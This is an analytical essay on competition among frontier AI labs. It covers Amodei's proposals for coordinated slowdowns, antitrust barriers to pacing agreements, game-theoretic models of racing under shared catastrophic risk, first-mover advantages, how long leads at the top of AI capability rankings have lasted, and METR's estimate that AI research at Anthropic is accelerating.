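The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The piece also questions METR's independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

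The family tie is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that METR has softened a finding. The contract is a more serious problem for Amodei's comparison with banks. A bank supervisor works for the state, whereas a contractor earning an average of $200 million a year from the company it inspects has a lot to lose by displeasing it. A rival deciding whether to stop would have to take that conflict of interest into account.

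### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He writes that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. His footnote, quoted in the law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements*, describes this support as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". A government could mediate between the labs while they work out limits, or it could exempt them from antitrust law. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the essay as a request for a waiver, which overlooks the option of mediation.

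The relevant law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. US courts condemn some agreements *per se*, without considering their effects or motives. These include price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

The court's choice of legal test would probably decide the case. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an output restriction, and that a safety motive is unlikely to justify an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each lab setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court. Existing statutes, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly protect such collaborations.

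The terms that make a pause credible can also make it more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Labs need these terms because each has a large incentive to break the pause. But the more precise the terms, the more the pause resembles a detailed agreement between competitors about when to release products.

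A lab can delay its own model without breaking any of these rules, but an agreement among labs to delay theirs might break them. This difference is behind OpenAI's reported request to some members of Congress for guidance on how far antitrust law would permit an industry-wide slowdown, described in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l’IA è legale*.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The two positions seem compatible, because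 the talks among the three labs appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a joint slowdown, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, and that the companies seemed to be asking for barriers that would keep challengers out. Cautious labs also have little official guidance to follow. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. In May, ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asked the two agencies for safe harbours, defined types of cooperation that regulators agree to leave alone. The agencies had issued nothing new when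 AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared in July.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may already have limited what the labs do together. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly ran a safety evaluation using only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this evaluation and the suggestion that antitrust concerns could hold back similar work on unreleased models. A lab would most need to know about unreleased models before agreeing to a pause. Commercial secrecy would also explain why the labs tested only released models, so the example doesn't show that antitrust law was the cause.

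Congress is considering a narrower measure, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that lawmakers have added the proposal to the annual defence bill. It would help labs warn one another, but it would not give them the right to agree on how fast to develop AI.

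Critics suspect that the labs want to form a cartel and are using safety as an excuse. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) observes that the limits Anthropic accepts for itself give it a competitive advantage only if the state also imposes them on its rivals. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish a cynical lab from a sincere one, because in a stag hunt, a lab that really fears a disaster also wants its rivals to be bound by the limits it accepts.

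Labs can slow down without an agreement between competitors in two ways. One is legislation that binds every lab. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The other is for each lab to watch its rivals and slow down when they do. In a 1993 case about prices, the US Supreme Court described this kind of parallel conduct as "not in itself unlawful". Pacing works the same way in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, where the firms never sign anything. Antitrust law therefore doesn't rule out mutual restraint, but it makes it harder for labs to discuss terms and exchange the evidence that would let them rely on each other's restraint.

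### Developers outside the agreement

A pact among American labs would not bind developers in China. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a follower that keeps working doesn't add to it until it catches up. Chinese developers would catch up in roughly the time they are now behind if American labs stopped completely, and would take somewhat longer if those labs only slowed down.

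The main disagreement is over how long the Western lead over China is and whether it is long enough. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese labs are "not far behind" on model intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic attributes this partly to chip smuggling and Chinese use of American computing power through data centres abroad. An analysis cited in Anthropic's paper put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had reason to stress how close the Chinese labs were. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead.

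Amodei thinks the time available could be enough. In September he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His third step is to seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls, which would preserve the lead that makes a slowdown feasible. He still rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

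The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied on 1 December that this leaves too little time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland writes that the American lead is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race regardless, he thinks American labs should resume, but go as slowly as they can without losing.

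Amodei and Lifland could agree on the exact length of the lead and still disagree about what to do, because the right choice also depends on how long safety research needs. A domestic slowdown might be possible without losing the lead if one more year of research would largely solve the problem, but almost certainly not if it needs ten. There is little evidence for either figure. Lifland's plan also faces the trust problem, since a pause sends a useful signal only if Chinese leaders would rather stop than catch up.

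The first reactions from the US and China were discouraging. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The White House did take steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two sides could use it to report accidents quickly, but not to check whether the other had stopped training.

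## Why a danger shared by all may not slow any one lab

Suppose three labs would each lose $1 trillion in a disaster. One of them can speed up, which would raise the risk of disaster by three percentage points and win it $40 billion of expected prize money from the other two. Speeding up adds 3% of $1 trillion, or $30 billion, to its own expected loss, so it expects to gain $10 billion overall and speeds up. The three labs together are $90 billion worse off, because each one's expected loss rises by $30 billion and the prize money only moves between them.

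The other two labs can make the same calculation. If all three speed up, none gains any prize money and the risk rises by nine points, which costs each lab $90 billion.

The lab that speeds up ignores the $60 billion in expected losses it imposes on its rivals, which is the *hazard externality*. It would hold back if it had to count the full $90 billion. It would also hold back if speed won it no prize money, because it would then take on its own $30 billion expected loss for no gain. These figures exclude people outside the industry, who would suffer most of the harm in a real catastrophe.

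### How much the contest and the externality add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much these two forces speed up a race between three labs. The model covers the *takeoff period*, which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps that share throughout. It also puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

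Safety researchers learn over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, which is dangerous in itself. Delay reduces the overall danger under Gan's main set of numbers.

If any of the three labs has a disaster, all three lose what they have at stake. If there is no disaster, they compete for a prize worth half of their combined stakes. Finishing first doesn't guarantee the prize, but a year's lead over two rivals that are level with each other raises a lab's chance of winning it from 33% to 55%.

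Suppose the labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. It would get its money sooner, which is worth 0.25% of its stake at Gan's discount rate of 3% a year. Its better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5%. Against this gain of 2.75%, the lab sets only its own third of the danger that its speed adds. It therefore accepts another month's delay only if the month is worth about 8.3%, three times 2.75%, in reduced danger to the industry. The general condition is

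$$m \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)w,$$

where $m$ is the fall in cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the takeoff period) from one more month's delay, $N$ is the number of labs, and $r$ is the monthly discount rate. The prize's share of the total stake is $w$, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds. Discounting supplies 0.25% of the 8.3%, the hazard externality 0.5% and the contest for the prize 7.5%.

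Under a common rule, the labs all finish together, so none can improve its odds of winning by hurrying. If they count the danger to all three labs, they would accept another month's delay even if it reduced the probability of disaster by as little as 0.25%. At the racing pace, a month's delay by every lab would lower that probability from 75% to about 73%, which is just enough to make a racing lab indifferent between delaying and not delaying.

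Gan's formulas give these results:

| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds them all | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
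| A common rule may delay them by a year at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The unrestricted common rule almost halts research, but capability still advances because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot. The rule also accounts only for the three labs' joint interest, not for anyone else's losses or how long the public would wait for the benefits.

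Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain in its odds of winning. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

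Those figures apply when racing carries a 75% chance of disaster. If the chance is 25%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, less than the externality's.

### More labs, open publication and restraint by one lab

With two labs racing, each would put 11% of its computing power into research, and the probability of disaster would be 53%. With four, each would put in 95%, everything except the share reserved for safety, and the probability would be 81%. An additional lab gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each lab counts a smaller share of the danger.

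This assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same no matter how many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. Consolidation can improve welfare in some of these cases, although antitrust authorities generally want more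 competitors.

The number of labs matters less if they can all see one another stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the upper limit on development in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more than two firms. The last firm still working would stop at the limit, so the second-to-last can safely stop there too, and so on back to the first.

Open publication could remove both the contest and the hazard externality. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead. More research by one lab would bring every lab closer to finishing and raise the danger to all of them in the same proportion, so that lab would face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

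This works only if labs publish all their research immediately. Publishing late or keeping some research private restores part of the contest, and a lab that published alone would give its rivals its findings and get nothing in return. Gan also treats the danger as AI escaping its developers' control, so the model leaves out the help that published findings might give terrorists. It also leaves out foreign rivals.

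If one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. The rivals slow down because they are more likely to win the prize and have more to lose in a disaster. But a head start counts for more when only two labs are in serious contention, which gives them a reason to speed up. In Gan's main case, the two effects cancel when the restrained lab slows only slightly. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

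Gan also expects a voluntary pledge by all three labs to fail. At the common pace, another month's delay is worth only 0.25%, far less than a racing lab needs to accept it. However, the labs in Gan's model choose their pace once, so they can't respond to a rival that breaks its promise. Pacing is sometimes an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms there can respond.

Safety audits do not remove the incentive to race either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much from hurrying. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would then put all their remaining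 computing power into research. They would speed up because further delay reduces the danger by less when safety is better. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

Better safety methods would have a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs would speed up, bringing it back up to 66%.

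More safety work still produces a fall of 21 points, slightly more than the 18 points one lab achieves by almost halting its research. By Gan's own figures, audits are well worth having if they increase safety work.

### The assumed strength of the contest

Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. At that pace, another month's delay is worth 8.3% in reduced danger. Discounting and the externality explain 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The size of the contest's effect is therefore an assumption. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning. Any other source of haste, such as a leader's wish to beat a particular rival, would also be counted as part of the contest's effect.

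The result is sensitive to the strength of the contest. If the contest were half as strong, labs would put 8% of their computing power into research and the probability of disaster would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would put in 95% and the probability would be 81%.

Discounting also matters, because investors in risky companies usually want a return of far more than 3% a year. At 12%, discounting and the externality would together account for 3 percentage points of the 8.3%, and the contest would account for the other 5.3.

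The 18-month takeoff period and the 75% risk are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The labs' payoffs also exclude customer revenue, and their computing power grows at the same rate whatever they do. Real labs buy chips partly with revenue from better models, so a common rule might also slow the growth of computing power.

If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes 50% a racing lab's best choice. The same danger then falls within fewer months, so a lab can avoid a lot of exposure by hurrying through the period. With a nine-month takeoff period, a lab whose rivals put in 50% would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as it could. If Gan keeps the original contest strength instead of fitting a new one, the labs race at the 95% limit.

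The fit also fails if the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the externality then push labs past 50% even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the corresponding figure in the model should be higher. Still, a lab leader who put the risk at 10% would race in this model even if speed didn't affect who won the prize.

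The other two failures occur when delay removes too little danger. This happens if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models rather than training stronger ones, or if a year's pause at the start would still leave the risk of disaster above about 49%. If extra time taught safety researchers nothing, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

### When the shared loss cancels

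In Gan's model, a greater danger slows a lab if competition stays equally strong, because each month of delay then removes more risk. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the disaster may make no difference in a race to deploy AGI first.

Tan's model has two players, mainly with the United States and China in mind, and either can deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost $I$. With probability $p$ the system is safe and worth $V$, of which a share $S$ goes to the other player, the follower. If it is unsafe, each player loses $D$. The payoffs are

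$$\text{Leader: } (1-S)pV-(1-p)D-I$$

$$\text{Follower: } SpV-(1-p)D$$

The expected loss from disaster, $(1-p)D$, is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)p},$$

and $D$ doesn't appear in this condition.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and is 80% likely to be safe. The winner takes all of that value, but each player would lose 500 in a disaster. Leading is worth $80 - 100 - 10 = -30$ and following is worth $-100$, so a player deploys even though it expects a net loss. If each player would instead lose 1,000 in a disaster, leading would be worth $-130$ and following $-200$, so leading would still be better by 70.

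In the example with a loss of 500, either player would deploy if AGI were worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster raises the upper value but not the lower one, so the region grows.

An accident short of extinction therefore wouldn't slow the race simply by persuading the players that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought. It might have some effect by making them doubt that their systems are safe, but in the example, halving the probability of safety to 40% would raise the point of deployment only from 12.5 to 25.

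The danger may even make a player hurry if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. If a disaster means a loss of 500, deploying first is worth an extra 50 to the player because, by its own estimate, that lowers the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. The extra 50 is more than the cost of 10, so the player would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium".

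### Liability and prize-sharing

A penalty paid only by the lab that deploys would stop the danger from cancelling out. Tan's proposal would require a lab to post money before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and to forfeit it if the lab deployed without independent safety certification. The money would have to be posted in advance because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential disaster.

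Tan sets the ideal liability at $2D$, the two players' combined loss. In the example, this liability is 1,000 and raises the point of deployment from 12.5 to 262.5, the value above which deployment benefits the two players taken together. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and he suggests the rule mainly as a guide for disasters that people would survive. A smaller liability still helps. In the example, a liability of 100 would raise the point of deployment to 37.5.

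The necessary deposit may also be smaller than Tan's formula implies. In the formula, the deployer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example. Under the actual proposal, a lab that deployed without certification would lose its deposit whether or not a disaster followed. A deposit of 200 would therefore deter the lab as much as a liability of 1,000 does in the formula.

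Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the follower part of the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a commitment to share very large profits from AI. If the players split the prize equally, neither gains by being first. A modest share has much less effect. In the example, guaranteeing the follower a quarter of the prize raises the point of deployment only from 12.5 to 25, and raising it to 262.5 requires a share of about 48%.

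Partial sharing works better in Gan's model, where labs choose how fast to go rather than making a single decision about whether to deploy. If the three labs agreed to share half the prize equally, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 49%. Liability that made each lab take into account all the danger it added would lower it to 33%. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage for the winner helps, because a mutual pause is then stable even if a disaster would do less damage.

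### Whether a greater danger can deter

Tan's conclusion seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms stop racing when the danger is high enough. Both models have rational players who would all suffer in a disaster, but they differ in what happens when a player holds back.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* |
|---|---|---|
| What does the second mover get? | Almost nothing if the winner's AGI is safe | Continuing profits from the technology it has built |
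| Does stopping lower the risk? | No, because the rival deploys an equally risky system at the same time | Yes, once both have stopped |
| Do rivals see a stop and respond? | No, the rival deploys anyway | Yes, and a rational rival stops too if the danger is high enough |

Whether a player should hold back depends mostly on how its rival would respond. Suppose that in the example with a loss of 500, the rival might hold back if the player does, in which case both get zero. Deploying is still worth $-30$. A player that holds back loses 100 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't, so holding back is better if the rival is more than 70% likely to do the same. If each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster, that threshold falls to 35%. The danger has no effect on the player's choice only when the rival is certain to deploy.

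Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the state has not to strike first. In the example, this would be like a lab being certain that its rival will also hold back. Real labs are probably somewhere between certain that a rival will wait and certain that it won't.

In *Racing to Ruin*, too, a firm keeps developing if it is sure its rival will never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, however, a leader may slow down even when it is sure of this.

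In Abraham and colleagues' game, if the danger is large enough, a lab's best reply to a rival's restraint is to hold back too. But once the rival hurries, the danger cancels out of the lab's decision, as it does in Tan's model. The second mover also gains something, because it can adopt the AGI that the first has built. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a front-runner that pauses may still win, which Tan's follower cannot do.

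Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas his players are already racing and can assume their rival will speed up. That would justify the cancellation if the rival's next move were already settled, but a lab decides again with each new model, and its rivals may respond differently each time. In Tan's own model, a system becomes safer the longer the players wait, so both would benefit if the rival delayed even briefly. He misses this benefit because he compares leading with following on the same date.

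Tan does allow that monitoring can change the players' behaviour. A leader that can verify its rival is far from being able to deploy can wait until deployment has a positive expected payoff. But he expects monitoring to have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a player that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize.

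## What the first lab gains and how long it keeps it

In their models, Tan assumes that the second player gets almost nothing once the winner has a safe AGI, and Gan assumes that the labs compete for half of everything they have at stake. How much a lab actually loses by coming second depends on whether the first lab can keep what it wins. Economists studied that question in other industries long before AI.

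### The gap between first and second prize

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race for a patent in which the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm decides once how much to spend on research, and spending more raises its chance of making the discovery in any given period.

If two labs have discovery rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the first lab wins with probability

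$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}.$$

If one lab's success rate is 0.6 a year and the other's is 0.4, their chances of finishing first are 60% and 40%. If the faster lab halves its rate to 0.3, its chance falls to 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Unlike the losers in Loury's model, a lab that comes second in AI probably gets something, and the larger that second prize is, the less the lab loses from the 17-point drop.

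| First prize | Second prize | Expected value at full speed | Expected value at half speed | Cost of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 64.0 | 48.6 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 992.0 | 988.6 | 3.4 |

If the first prize becomes ten times as large but the gap between first and second prize stays at 20, a lab loses no more by finishing second. So a lab can believe that AGI will be worth an enormous amount and still have little reason to hurry, as long as the runner-up does nearly as well.

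Now suppose a disaster would destroy both prizes, and the lab could eliminate the danger by halving its speed. With prizes of 100 and 80, it would slow down if the risk at full speed were above 3.7%. With prizes of 100 and 10, it would slow down only if that risk were above 24%.

These calculations leave out the lab's preference for getting a prize sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, halving its speed would reduce the present value of its expected prize by about 3.4 even if both prizes were worth 100, because it would have to wait longer for either one, a loss unrelated to rivalry.

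Loury found that an extra competitor makes each firm spend less, although the discovery comes sooner. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) instead assumed that firms pay for research continuously until one succeeds, and found that each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. Their model fits AI labs better because labs pay for staff and computing power as they go.

In both of these models, firms choose once and can't react. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) lets them watch each other and respond. If the follower can't leapfrog the leader, even a tiny head start can end the race, because the leader can match any burst of effort. The follower gives up, and the leader can then continue at its own pace. The follower stays in if it might overtake, either because the leader would notice a burst too late or because one lucky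 breakthrough could put the follower ahead.

Competition would therefore ease if one lab had a clear lead that the others couldn't overturn. It is fiercest before that, when the labs are close and each thinks the lead is still open. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, these older models don't include disasters, so a fierce race in them wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone.

### Three ways to keep an early lead

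Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) groups the advantages of being first into three kinds: technological leadership, early control of scarce assets, and customers who find it hard to switch. Their later paper, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), connects these advantages to the resources a firm starts with. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a firm with better people may arrive first and stay ahead without gaining anything from being first.

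A technical lead lasts only if rivals can't copy it. Drug companies have patents, but frontier labs rely mostly on secrecy. When METR examined research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the causes of the company's faster progress were commercially sensitive, and that disclosing them might give others "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the danger. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

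Secrecy has limits. Researchers take what they know to their next employer, as Jumper could when he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Rivals also learn from a release that something is possible, even if they don't learn how it was done.

Scarce assets help the first mover if it buys them before their price reflects their later value. That is hard with chips now that every lab expects a shortage. The stock of chips is also growing quickly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a lab that owned every AI chip in the world and bought no more would have 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. A lab has to keep buying to stay ahead, so its future purchasing power matters more than how early it started.

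Working data centres with a power supply may give a longer-lasting advantage. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to the same paper. If new sites become harder to get, existing ones become more valuable.

Researchers are scarce too, but they can leave. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, even if nobody left, half to two-thirds of a lab's staff at the end of a year would have joined during that year. The early team soon becomes a minority, though it can still be very valuable.

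The evidence that customers stay with the first lab is weaker. Kavukcuoglu's remark that people readily change platforms suggests that switching is easy, at least for consumers. A company that has built its software, security checks and staff training around one model would take longer to move. Lieberman and Montgomery write that buyers who can't judge quality tend to stay with the first brand that worked for them. But AI models are fairly easy to compare, because their makers and outside testers publish scores on the same tests.

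### What a follower gains by waiting

Lieberman and Montgomery list four advantages that followers have over pioneers: they can copy the pioneer's work cheaply, wait until it is clear what sells, enter when the technology changes, and exploit an established firm's reluctance to abandon what it has built.

Copying could save labs a lot of money because most research computing goes into finding out what works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. A rival that knows which experiments succeeded can skip many of the failures. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview showed that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before answering. By January 2025, DeepSeek had its own reasoning model.

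A follower can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The leader supplies those answers whenever it sells access to its model. It can try to detect and block suspicious customers, but it can't stop supplying answers altogether without giving up that business.

Training costs fall even for a lab that copies nothing directly. According to estimates in Cunningham and colleagues' survey, the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls 3- to 10-fold each year. A lab that matches a model six months late would then need 42% to 68% less computing power. Some of the gains may appear only at a large scale, however. For small models, by one estimate, pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, becomes only 1.5 times as efficient each year, so a six-month wait would save just 18%.

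The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, its capabilities index. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, almost the same as the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power for training, though it labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from better methods and how much from imitation or distillation.

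### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it kept the highest score on the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the top position changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* announced the finding in July 2026.

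The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a lab can displace its own model by releasing a better one. Between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and mid-June 2026, six new models took first place in Epoch AI's scores, but the lead changed labs only twice. Google took it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI regained it with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI led for all but 23 days of those ten months.

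The leading lab was only slightly ahead. On one day in February, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 0.3 points apart. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, each with a margin of error of several points. A rival that close behind could plausibly believe that its next release would win, and the 1983 model predicts that competitors race hardest under those conditions.

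Amodei gave a more recent estimate on 30 November 2026, saying in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He had a reason to describe the race as close, because he was explaining why a six-week delay in training was a substantial concession. Still, a typical model holds the lead for only slightly longer than six weeks.

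Followers further back have also stayed within a year or so. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. An October 2025 estimate had put the gap at three months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 153.2 in May 2026, about what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier.

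DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge over the pack has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the lead because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary. The average gap between open and closed models, for example, is eight points, only about 5% of a frontier score. But Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and at that rate eight points is equivalent to about 3.4 times as much compute. The time rivals take to catch up supports DeLong's conclusion better, because if customers can get the same capability elsewhere within a few months, the first lab can't gain much more than the second.

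### Whether AI research could make a lead last

If AI systems came to do much of AI research, past leads would be a poor guide to how long future ones would last. A lab with the best model could use it to build the next one before its rivals had anything comparable, and each new model would speed up work on the one after it.

The best evidence comes from one lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, examined whether the lab's models were improving faster than before. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3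 or 3 times would not have surprised it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes these conclusions and argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR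 includes models from all developers.

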